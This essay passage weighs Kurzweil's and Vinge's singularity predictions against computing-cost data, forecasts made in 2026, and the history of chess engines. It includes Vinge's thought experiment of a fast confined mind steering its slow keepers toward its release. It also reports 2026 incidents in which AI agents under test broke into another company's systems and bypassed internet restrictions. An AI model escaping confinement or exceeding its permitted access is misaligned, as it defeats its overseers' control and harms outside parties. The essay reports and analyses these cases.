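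AI Impacts also notes that the calculation counts the computers produced in a year, when it should count all those in use. This makes little difference if computers last only a few years. A more serious problem is that the calculation treats computing power as if it were intelligence.

### Why 2029, and what Kurzweil has changed

Kurzweil first predicted in a 1999 book that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In 2005 he supported the date by forecasting that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain by about 2020, and that scientists would have effective models of every region of the brain by the mid-2020s. He therefore expected the software to be ready roughly a decade after the hardware.

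Kurzweil has since explained the date differently. On the radio programme Science Friday, he said he had calculated that matching people would take about a trillion calculations per second, and that his graph showed this happening in 2029. A trillion is ten thousand times less than the 10^16 in his 2005 book. Perhaps he meant a trillion per dollar, since the graph shows calculations per second for each dollar, but $1,000 would then still buy only a tenth of the book's figure. The date stayed the same even though the calculation behind it changed this much, so it cannot depend very closely on the calculation.

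In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates. He still expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, and has a bet on it with Mitch Kapor under rules he considers much stricter than usual. He thinks a machine that can pass will be so far ahead of the best people in most fields that it will have to hide some of its abilities to seem human.

Elsewhere he has made a broader prediction. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. That would include nursing a patient and rewiring a house, which nobody can test by exchanging text messages, so a chatbot that won him the bet in 2029 would not show that the broader prediction is true.

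Kurzweil's description of the 2045 event has changed more. In the 2024 book, the singularity is when people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by connecting their brains to computers. Even if all ten billion people did this, total intelligence would grow only a few millionfold, hundreds of times less than the billionfold increase in the 2005 version. The new version also requires technology for linking brains to computers, which the old calculation did not.

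### What the price of computing has done since 2005

By Kurzweil's own reckoning, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation. That is a large improvement, equal to a doubling about every sixteen months. But he had said computing was doubling every year, which would have meant an increase of about 262,000-fold over those eighteen years, so his forecast was about 23 times too high.

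Kurzweil also predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020. His graph alone gave 2025, but he chose the earlier date because he was counting on specialised chips and borrowed capacity. The table compares the prediction with three figures published around the time of the 2024 book. The lowest is from David Honigmann's review in the *Spectator*, and the highest is from the Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, in which Kurzweil summarises the book.

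| Source | Calculations per second for $1 | For $1,000 | Share of the predicted 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honigmann | 48 billion | 4.8 × 10^13 | 0.5 per cent |
| Science Friday | 135 billion | 1.35 × 10^14 | 1.4 per cent |
| Next Big Idea Club | 500 billion | 5 × 10^14 | 5 per cent |

The three figures differ by a factor of ten, depending on the machine and price chosen. The middle one agrees with the 11,200-fold increase if the starting point is Honigmann's figure of 12 million for 2005. None comes close to the prediction. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay based on Kurzweil's own data, likewise puts computing per $1,000 in 2023 about a hundred times below his projection. This comparison may even be generous to him. In 2001 he assumed that computers would mostly do the simple calculations of neural networks, which he thought were at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary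 ones, so his projection already included that saving.

If the doubling time stayed at sixteen months, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2031, and 10^26 in the mid-2070s. The trend Kurzweil now reports therefore does not lead to his date of 2045. The mid-2070s date is not a forecast, since a trend can easily change within fifty years.

He has also stopped describing the trend as a double exponential. In 2001 he stressed that his data curved upwards on a logarithmic graph, where ordinary exponential growth would form a straight line. On Science Friday he later called the trend "an absolutely straight line". The later description seems more accurate, because the price data from 1939 onwards give an average doubling time of about eighteen months, not much longer than the recent sixteen. His law has held up well so far on exponential growth, but not on the acceleration that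 his 2045 date depends on.

A constant doubling time also makes the date more sensitive to mistakes. Kurzweil argued in 2005 that underestimating the brain's computing capacity a thousandfold would delay the singularity by only about eight years, and that even a billionfold error would delay it by only about twenty-one. With a constant doubling time of sixteen months, the delays would be about thirteen and forty years.

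### Milestones and S-shaped curves

Kurzweil also supports the law with a history of milestones. Cells took billions of years to appear, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. By the year 1000, a major change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 it took a few years. He concludes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the year-2000 rate. Getting this figure requires counting each decade at the speed it reaches by its end. If the speed rises continuously, the total is nearer 15,000 years.

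The lack of a rule for what counts as a milestone weakens this evidence. People know far more about the recent past, so they can divide it into smaller steps. A list that includes both the first cells and the World Wide Web will show milestones becoming more frequent, but part of that acceleration may come from how the list was made. The price per calculation does not have this problem, although it is a much narrower measure of progress.

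The forecaster Theodore Modis objects to the shape of the curve as well. He says nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, describes real growth better. World population and American oil production looked exponential for a time before they levelled off. Kurzweil writes of a "knee" in the curve, after which growth seems to explode. Modis argues that if the curve is logistic, the quantity will increase only about a hundredfold after the knee.

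Kurzweil would agree about any single technology. He expects each one to follow an S-shaped curve and a new one to take over when it is exhausted. This has happened at least four times in computing, which is a good reason not to assume that the trend will end when one technology does. But a successor is not guaranteed. After the moon landing of 1969, for example, no new technology kept human space travel growing.

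*Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near* suggests that Kurzweil chose his examples to fit his argument. The second chapter of the 2005 book has many graphs of exponential growth, in memory chips, genetic databases and internet hosts, but leaves out the many technologies that have not grown this way. The criticism is fair, though it weakens the claim that the law covers all technology more than it weakens the forecast for computers.

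### Why hardware does not supply the software

In 2001 Kurzweil called enough computing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for intelligence. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain's methods. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and scientists already had models of a couple of dozen regions, so he thought it conservative to expect models of the rest by the mid-2020s.

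AI Impacts points out that this argument shows only that brain science was advancing quickly in some sense. Kurzweil did not measure how many years of work remained, or compare the pace with that of hardware. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly objected that Kurzweil confused collecting data about the brain with understanding it. He thought the data might grow exponentially while understanding grew only linearly, as had happened in genetics after sequencing became cheap. Linden seems to have been right about the timetable, since nobody had working models of the whole human brain by October 2026.

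In his 2024 book, Kurzweil credits a Google computing service of 2023 with about 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second. By his own estimate of the brain, that equals the computing power of 2,600 people. But no one who rented the service in 2023 could make it do everything that even one person can. Vinge had expected much the same gap between hardware and software.

In 2001 Kurzweil also mentioned another way to get the software, in which computers would learn to read and then work through all of the world's literature. He expected them to understand what they read by the 2010s. The language models of the early 2020s learned from enormous amounts of text, using neural networks that would have been far too expensive to train in 2001. He was right that AI would advance as computing became cheaper, but it advanced by a method he had treated as less important than copying the brain.

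### How his forecasts have done

Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust the dates, but a forecaster who judges his own forecasts can be generous in doubtful cases. Forecasts that came with a date and a fairly clear result are a safer test. The table lists five from his 2001 essay and his account of the 2005 book.

| Forecast | Due | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second | about 2020 | Not yet, on the figures above |
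| Computers read documents and model what they have read | 2010s | Largely true, a few years late |
| Medicine can overcome most major diseases and greatly slow ageing | 2010s | False |
| Scientists have effective models of all regions of the brain | mid-2020s | False so far |
| Table-top machines make almost any product from cheap materials | 2020s | Not yet |

Five forecasts are too few to give a success rate, and a different selection might look better or worse. Still, Kurzweil seems to have done better with computers than with biology or nanotechnology. *Halfway to the Singularity* also describes him as better at predicting the direction of change than its speed, and less accurate the further ahead he looks. The difference between fields matters for his remaining dates, because the 2029 forecast is mostly about computers. The new version of his 2045 forecast depends on nanotechnology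 inside the human brain, and his record on nanotechnology is poor.

Many AI experts have expected human-level AI later than Kurzweil does. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page that collects his recent statements, he recalls a conference that Stanford held about his prediction in 2000, attended by several hundred AI experts. He says about 80 per cent of them agreed that machines would reach human-level intelligence but thought it would take a hundred years. In his 2024 book he cites a 2018 survey in which experts still expected it only around 2060.

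Kurzweil also cites Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, who estimated in October 2014 that machines were at least two decades away from describing the content of an image. The next month, Google presented a system that could do it. Kurzweil had every reason to choose these examples, but many experts clearly have moved towards his date. Their agreement makes 2029 less eccentric than it was in 1999, but it doesn't make the date correct, because experts who were once too cautious can overreact.

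### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters still mean different things when they give a date for advanced AI. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI set itself a target for an automated AI researcher. *The Decoder* reported in May that Jack Clark of Anthropic had given probabilities for an AI system that builds its own successor. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, runs separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

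| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Jack Clark | An AI system builds its successor with no human involvement | about 30 per cent by 2027, 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
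| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the second column. An AI system could design its successor without being able to replace a good lawyer, a good translator and a good head teacher, so someone could accept both Clark's probabilities and the experts' date of 2050. OpenAI's date is a target rather than an ordinary forecast, and a company may set an ambitious target to attract staff and investors, or because it hopes to come close.

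The experts' date of 2050 applies only if most of the panel agrees, before 2100, that such AI exists. Their median answer gave that an 80 per cent chance. If it happens, the chance of such AI by 2050 is 50 per cent, so the overall chance is roughly 40 per cent, and the experts' unconditional date would be even later. However, the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

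The AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, is closer to Kurzweil in method because it uses a measured trend. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. If the horizon kept doubling at that pace, AI systems at the end of 2030 would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person between 50 and 150 working years.

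That calculation has an advantage over Kurzweil's because it extrapolates what AI systems can do rather than the price of the hardware. But it is still a rule fitted to past data. It extends far beyond the 16 hours up to which METR considers its present tasks reliable, and nobody can time a person on a task that takes longer than a career.

### What Vinge's window still requires

Nobody created greater-than-human intelligence before 2005, so the lower limit of Vinge's window has held. The upper limit will hold if someone creates it by the end of 2030, even if it hasn't by then set off an intelligence explosion or brought the billionfold increase in intelligence that Kurzweil predicts for 2045.

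An automated researcher that was only as good as OpenAI's staff would meet the company's target, but that is not quite enough, because it would not be more intelligent than they are. However, Vinge recognised a "weak superhumanity", in which a mind like ours runs much faster, and an automated researcher that did a year's work in a week would probably qualify. He thought strong superhumanity would take more than speed, and suggested that a dog's mind could run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years without reaching a single human insight.

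High test scores would not settle the matter either, since AI agents can score well and still handle open research questions badly, as they did with the NeurIPS papers. A reasonable standard would be that AI systems choose and answer research questions better than the leading people in most fields, without anyone correcting them. Clark's probabilities and OpenAI's target leave time for this before 2031, but the Metaculus date for general AI is nearly two years too late, and the experts' date is about twenty years too late.

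People working with machines could also meet the definition, and Vinge thought this route was probably easier than building an AI from nothing. He sometimes used a looser standard, writing in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. If that were enough, superhuman intelligence would have arrived twelve years before his window opened, so the standard here has to be stricter. To count, such a team would have to solve problems that no group of people could solve without the machines, however long they had, and do so in most fields, not just those that need a lot of calculation.

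## Vinge's claim that earlier models must be discarded (1993)

Vinge also claimed that people would have to discard their models once greater-than-human intelligence arrived. This goes beyond his prediction of when it would arrive, because it could arrive within his window without making the future any harder to foresee. He supported the claim with a comparison to evolution and the experience of science-fiction writers.

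Vinge pointed out that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work. When soot darkens the trees, for example, a species of moth gets darker only as birds eat the pale moths and the dark ones breed. People can simulate things in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines could run such simulations faster still, and Vinge thought this would make the future as different from the human past as people are from other animals.

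This is a good reason to expect faster change but a weaker reason to discard models, because the arrival of people did not abolish the rules that applied to animals. An observer who had studied every species on Earth two million years ago could have predicted that no animal would ever reach the Moon. That was a fitted rule, and it would have seemed safe but turned out wrong. The observer would have been right to predict that large animals would always need food and water, which is a structural rule that still holds for astronauts.

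Vinge's other reason came from "hard" science fiction, whose writers try to work out realistically what technology could do. They could once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead. By the 1980s, he wrote, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a time after human beings. But novelists need characters whose thoughts a reader can follow, so a mind nobody can imagine from the inside is a much bigger problem for them than for forecasters. An insurer, for example, can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without imagining what their owners will be thinking.

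### Fast minds and different minds

How much people would have to discard depends on which of Vinge's two kinds of superior mind arrives. To show what weak superhumanity, which is greater speed alone, could do, he asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. A minute for the masters would last nearly two years for the prisoner, who would have time to think of "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge concluded that people could not safely confine even a weakly superhuman machine.

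Such a mind would be dangerous, but it would give little reason to discard earlier models. Its motives and ways of thinking would be familiar, and it would still have to wait for any experiment that takes a fixed time. Its discoveries would be roughly the ones that people would have made several centuries later.

Strong superhumanity meant a different kind of mind, not just a faster one, and Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak, merely faster kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the singularity. He wrote most fully about how such minds would communicate. They could share whole memories, which people can only describe to each other. They could also copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on.

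### What Vinge expected to fail

The table lists four assumptions that Vinge expected to fail, with what he thought might remain of each.

| Assumption | Why it would fail | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| People are the authors of progress | Superior minds would do the inventing | Progress itself, much faster than before |
| Each person has one self with fixed limits | Minds could copy, merge and resize parts of themselves | Knowledge, memory and thought |
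| Everyone dies | A mind might last as long as the universe could be made to | The need to change, since no mind could stay the same for ever |
| Good and evil concern separate minds | Nobody could say clearly where one mind ended and another began | Some notions of ethics, perhaps including rules about how superiors treat inferiors |

Vinge thought an immortal mind would have to keep growing. If its capacity stayed fixed, after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. He wondered how much fellow-feeling the larger mind would eventually have with the person it had once been.

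Vinge mentioned a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he remembered as Good's, that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He also thought the rate at which two minds exchanged information might help decide whether they counted as one mind or two.

All four assumptions are about people and minds, not matter or energy. In the original essay, Vinge wrote of throwing away "all the previous rules", but a revised version, *Technological Singularity*, has "all the human rules". The revised wording fits his examples better and makes the claim much weaker.

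### Four readings of the claim

Even the revised wording is ambiguous. Vinge might have meant that people could not predict what a superior mind would do next, or how things would turn out. He might also have meant that the terms people use to make predictions would stop applying, or that past cases would no longer be a guide.

#### Particular acts

There is an argument that nobody can predict what a superior mind will do. If you could always tell which move a stronger chess player would make, you could make the same moves and play just as well, so the other player would not be stronger. You could predict a chess program's moves by running a second copy of it, but the copy, rather than you, would be working out the moves.

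This argument is sound, but it shows only that you cannot predict every act. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal, and a superhuman doctor would presumably still start by stopping a patient's bleeding. Most patients already can't predict what a surgeon will do during an operation, but they still think they know something about how it is likely to go.

#### Outcomes

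In Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky uses the chess computer Deep Blue to explain why a smarter agent's unpredictable acts can have predictable results. Deep Blue's makers knew which positions it preferred and that it would try to steer the game towards them, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty". As a program becomes more intelligent, people become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final outcome.

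Suppose a spectator thinks that a game could continue in 1,000 equally likely ways, and that the computer wins in 990 of them. The spectator gives each continuation a probability of only 0.1 per cent but gives the computer a 99 per cent chance of winning. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes to it, so an outcome can be likely even when every route is improbable. The outcomes of a superior mind's acts may therefore still be predictable even if the acts are not.

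Vinge's own example of the prisoner illustrates this. He predicts that the prisoner will escape but does not say what advice will make that possible. He could not have used the example if he had thought all outcomes were unpredictable.

However, these predictions depend on knowing the agent's goal. Deep Blue's makers chose its goal, and Vinge assumes that his prisoner wants to be free. If nobody knows a machine's goals, its intelligence makes the outcome harder to predict, unless most agents would share certain goals whatever else they wanted. Even knowing the machine's main goal may not be enough, because people might correctly predict that it would cure a disease and still be badly surprised by what else it did in the process. Some outcomes are therefore predictable, but perhaps not the ones people care about most.

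#### Categories

A model can also fail because its terms no longer apply. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* distinguishes two ways people can fail to foresee an AI system's solutions. In the milder case, the system does something they did not think of. In the stronger case, they do not know all the rules that apply and might not recognise the solution even if someone told them about it in advance. The example of the stronger case is a person from the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner.

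That person would not understand the blueprint but would notice that the room was getting cooler. Categories that describe how something works can therefore fail while those that describe its results still apply. Strong superhumanity would be a harder case, because the categories for results could fail too. If a city's inhabitants shared memories all day and separated at night, a forecast that ten million people would live there in 2060 would be neither right nor wrong until someone decided how to count them. A law that gives each person one vote would have the same problem.

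This reading seems to best fit what Vinge wrote about the self and ethics. But rules could still apply to such minds. Companies already merge, split and buy parts of each other, and lawyers have worked out who owes the debts afterwards. Other forecasts would be unaffected, since people could still measure the city's electricity use however many minds lived in it.

#### Past cases

Vinge gave a reason to distrust forecasts based on similar past cases when he explained, in a message of September 1998, why he preferred the word "singularity" to "horizon". He said that earlier technologies had also made the future impossible to foresee, but the human mind had been flexible enough to cope when it arrived. He expected the coming change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human being.

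Vinge's point is a good answer to the common reassurance that people will find new work because they have done so before. A farm worker in 1800 could not have predicted the job of a software engineer, but people learned to do it. Such successes, however many, are evidence about the future only if people can still learn new work at least as well as machines can.

This is harder to extend to every past case, because Vinge relied on one himself. He wrote that he had "only analogies" for what would happen a month or two after the singularity, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind. If nothing in the past resembled the singularity, that analogy would be useless too. He must therefore think some precedents still apply, and the rest of the dispute is about which ones.

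### The discussion of 1998

Several of these points came up in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which the economist Robin Hanson organized to try to get people to examine the idea more carefully. He invited thirty-four people to comment, and thirteen did. Good was invited but did not reply. Vinge answered the comments, and a public discussion followed on a mailing list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

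Bostrom, one of the thirteen, separated unpredictability from the claims about rapid progress and superintelligence, and thought it a mistake to include it in the definition of a singularity. He pointed out that unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that people can know nothing about the later world, not just that they know little about it now. If this were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell what effect their actions would have.

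He himself expected a superintelligence to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several agents competed, he expected economic reasoning to explain some of their behaviour. He also thought people could predict much from the values of whoever created the superintelligence, because it would have the power to make the world fit those values. The future might therefore have only a few likely outcomes, one for each set of values the creators might plausibly hold.

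Bostrom acknowledged that knowing the machine's values might not tell people what the world would look like. For example, it might be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure. He also assumed that the creators would make no serious mistake in giving the machine their values. That assumption now seems the weakest part of his case, since AI companies still have trouble keeping their systems within the limits of a task. His objection to complete unpredictability is stronger than his own predictions, because it requires only that people can know something about the future.

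Hanson objected to the comparison with goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly, not because people are a certain number of steps above them. People have language and general ideas about minds, and groups of people already understand things that no single member does. He thought the future was as hard to predict as usual, with no point beyond which prediction became impossible. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had led many intelligent people to stop thinking about the subject, and asked Vinge to disown it.

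As the argument continued on the mailing list, Hal Finney suggested that even insects predict people quite well in the few ways that matter to insects (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches have long thrived around humans. People might likewise predict some simple things about superior minds without understanding their thoughts.

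This reply is clever but not very comforting. Insects acquired their habits over many generations in which the less successful ones died, and people would not have that long to adjust. Those habits also fail against new inventions, as when moths circle an electric lamp. A partial model may work well for a long time and then fail completely in the one case that matters.

#### How Vinge replied

Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable" than that of the past. He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible. His intuition also favoured the strong form, which holds that superhuman minds are unknowable, but he admitted he had no decisive argument against Hanson.

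He had also come to find a more ordinary picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person and depends on unconscious processes far more powerful than ours. Such a mind would seem to have extraordinarily good intuition. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, thought that companies already work somewhat like this. No single employee understands everything about a Boeing 747, and the chief executive bases decisions on more information than any one person could process. If Sullivan is right, people already have some experience of predicting superhuman organisations, mostly by looking at what those organisations stand to gain.

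Vinge said he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds despite his doubts, and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death" to do so. This concedes much of Bostrom's practical point, since speculation could hardly save lives if people learned nothing from it. Hanson still concluded that Vinge's concept amounted to saying that superhuman minds would bring big changes, and that Vinge was unwilling to defend his views on how soon and how fast.

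The mild claim is much easier to accept than the strong one, but it only requires people to trust some of their models less, not to discard them. Vinge kept the stronger language, however. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand summarises a later talk in which Vinge still thought a singularity the most likely outcome and described what lies beyond it as "unknowable".

### The rule that competition defeats a ban

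Vinge was confident about one old rule, that competitors will pursue an advantage. He wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got it first. For the same reason, he thought building strict rules into the machines would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able and competitors would prefer the more dangerous kind.

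Like his dates, the rule concerns only the time before the singularity, so it does not contradict his claim about models. But it is a structural rule, which holds only as long as the incentives behind it do. In 1998 he described how badly those incentives could work. In his scenario, two countries have military programmes to build a superior mind. Each believes the first to succeed will win permanently, and both take enormous risks in the final hours.

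The events of 2026 gave some reason to question the rule. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, *Axios* reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. After another incident in September, the company announced a wider pause, which the Press Trust of India covered in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

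These decisions show that a developer can stop despite competition. OpenAI held back a product and interrupted its training while it had strong rivals, and no law forced it to. Vinge's rule, though, is that one developer's restraint will not keep the technology from being built. Anthropic released a new model and Google announced another in the last ten days of September, so OpenAI's pause did not stop the industry.

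A company may also pause for reasons consistent with competition. Suppose each month of delay costs it $1 billion, and releasing an unreliable model carries a one in ten chance of a disaster that would cost it $30 billion. The expected loss is $3 billion, so if a delay would remove the danger, the company gains from waiting as long as the delay is less than three months. It has no such reason to wait if the disaster would mainly harm other people.

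A policy change at Anthropic fits Vinge's rule more directly. In February 2026 the company dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so it is unlikely to let a rival overtake it for the sake of safety.

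The pauses were too short, and involved too few developers, to settle the matter. A better test would be a company that held back for a year or more while a rival clearly overtook it, or a ban that all the leading countries kept although each could gain by breaking it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for coordination between companies and cooperation between countries in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If the members of such an agreement could verify that the others were complying, each would have less reason to fear that someone else would get there first, the fear on which Vinge's rule depends.

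## Chess after computers surpassed people

No machine yet outdoes people in every field, so nobody can test Vinge's claim directly. But machines have been better than every human chess player for about twenty years, and we can now check people's expectations about what this would do to the game.

### From Deep Blue to Stockfish 19

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov recalls playing thirty-two chess computers at once at an exhibition in Hamburg in 1985. In 1997, as world champion, he lost a six-game match to one computer, IBM's Deep Blue, by 3½ to 2½. Naughton notes in *Kasparov* that a one-game margin might not seem much, and that six games are too few to show which side is stronger. Kasparov drew another match against a machine in 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?* Juul (2010), in *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess*,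 quotes him as writing that such matches held little interest before 1994 or after 2004, because computers "quickly went from too weak to too strong".

In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It beat Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess programs, by a large margin over 100 games, as ChessBase (2017) reported. In twelve 100-game matches between the two programs, AlphaZero won 290 games, drew 886 and lost 24, according to BusinessWorld's *Chess Piece*.

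Stockfish has since adopted a neural network. Its developers say Stockfish 14, released in 2021, is at least 400 rating points stronger than the version that was a top engine in 2016. They train the program on positions scored by Leela, another strong engine, so chess engines already help to improve chess engines. But the gains per release have not grown. The last four releases gained up to 50, 46, 46 and 44 points, the last of them being Stockfish 19 in 2026.

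### Why the stronger side still wins

The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a gap of 400 points, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91 per game. The formula doesn't predict any moves, but it implies that over 100 games Stockfish 14 should score about 91 points against the 2016 version, which could already beat any human player. Stockfish 14 might win 91 games and lose 9, or win 82 and draw 18.

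A rating gap partly summarizes past results, but the formula also makes predictions that could fail. If A scores 0.76 against B, and B scores 0.76 against C, then A should score 0.91 against C, even if A and C have never played each other. The formula doesn't depend on whether the players are people or machines, so there was no particular reason for it to fail when machines took the lead. Stockfish's developers still use it to measure each new version.

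Elo ratings measure differences in skill poorly when many games are drawn. AlphaZero won twelve games against Stockfish for every one it lost, but so many were drawn that it scored only 61 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of about 78 points. If both sides play well enough never to lose, each scores 50 per cent, even if one is much better. A gap measured in fast games may therefore overstate the advantage in slow ones, where the weaker side has time to find the drawing moves.

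### People and engines as a team

Vinge suggested in 1993 that some chess tournaments should admit human-computer teams. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but he thought few researchers had asked how a person might use that power "to get something even better". He hoped such teams would do for research on extending human intelligence what computer entrants had done for AI. In later comments, published in Reason's *Rainbows and Artificial Intelligence*, he still favoured the idea and noted that Kasparov had also proposed it.

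In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mix of players and computers. Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes Kasparov as saying that the prize money attracted several groups of grandmasters, each with several computers. According to the account quoted on the blog Teeming Multitudes (2010), Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop, and the winners were two American amateurs who used three computers at once. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines, which he said outweighed both the grandmasters' knowledge and the other teams' computing power.

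The expectation that a person with an engine beats the engine alone was right in 2005 but is much harder to support now. Ozymandias (2019), writing on a forum for this kind of chess, counted only three sponsored events worth mentioning in the previous decade, the last of them in 2017. Better evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines.

Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to beat opponents who also had engines. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling, which would have left him a pawn ahead. He knew that his opponent could then block the position and draw, and he found a rook move that led to a winning ending instead. Neural-network engines have since made such discoveries very rare. Edwards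 won his title with just two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses.

The next final ended in August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 of the 136 games were draws and that the other ten were wins only because one of the players had died. Ten people shared the title. The organisers could not find the usual seventeen qualified players for the following final, so they started it with fifteen.

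The finalists could all use similar engines, so if people still contributed much, the better analysts should have beaten the others. None did, which suggests that people now add too little to win a game at this level. They may still add something, since no engine entered alone, and a small contribution would not affect the results if both sides could already draw.

A team of a person and an engine can beat the engine alone only if the person can tell when the engine is wrong. Suppose the two disagree about ten moves. If the person is right about six of them, the team does better by overruling the engine. If the engine is right about nine and the person cannot tell which is the tenth, the team does best by always accepting the engine's move, and it then plays exactly as well as the engine. The belief that teams beat engines was therefore a rule that depended on a condition, and that condition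 slowly stopped holding. Edwards dates the change to the early 2020s, more than twenty years after Deep Blue. Vinge considered such teams the easier route to superhuman intelligence. They did lead in chess for a time, but their lead ended once engines no longer had weaknesses that a person could reliably spot.

### Whether people lost interest

The *Los Angeles Times* headline expressed a common worry that chess would seem pointless once a machine could win. The evidence since then is patchy, but it counts against the strongest version of that worry. People still wanted to know who would win the final of the 2025 Women's World Cup, even though a free program could have beaten both players. During the final, FIDE (2025), the international chess federation, reported an unofficial poll of 10,000 viewers in which 52 per cent favoured Divya Deshmukh and 48 per cent Humpy Koneru.

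One poll cannot show whether the audience has grown or shrunk since 1997, which would require viewing or attendance figures from before and after Deep Blue. Even in correspondence chess, players below the top level have kept playing. Tani counted 1,086 entries in title-qualifying tournaments in 2024, up from 1,023 in 2023.

People mostly gave up the chess contests whose results they could predict, and games between two people are as uncertain as ever. Matches between champions and computers stopped being interesting when the computer was sure to win, and it is hard to find players for a correspondence final when everyone expects sixteen draws.

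### Opening and sacrifice principles

Beginners learn that a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one. They also learn to develop their pieces early, keep the king safe, and not give up pieces without a clear return. AlphaZero was a good test of these principles because it had no human games to copy them from.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human concepts and those that formed in AlphaZero's network during training. Using about 100,000 human games, they looked for simple combinations of the network's internal values that matched concepts such as king safety. According to The Decoder, the network learned the values of the pieces first and much of basic opening knowledge soon after. A match shows that the network contains the information, but not that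 it uses the information as a person would. The matches still suggest that the human principles are mostly right, since they would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

AlphaZero differed from them mainly in the weight it gave to material, the total value of a side's pieces. According to *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, AlphaZero's assessment of material grew closer to Stockfish 8's for part of its training and then moved away again. In some positions where a well-taught player would keep the queen, AlphaZero gives it up for advantages that appear only many moves later.

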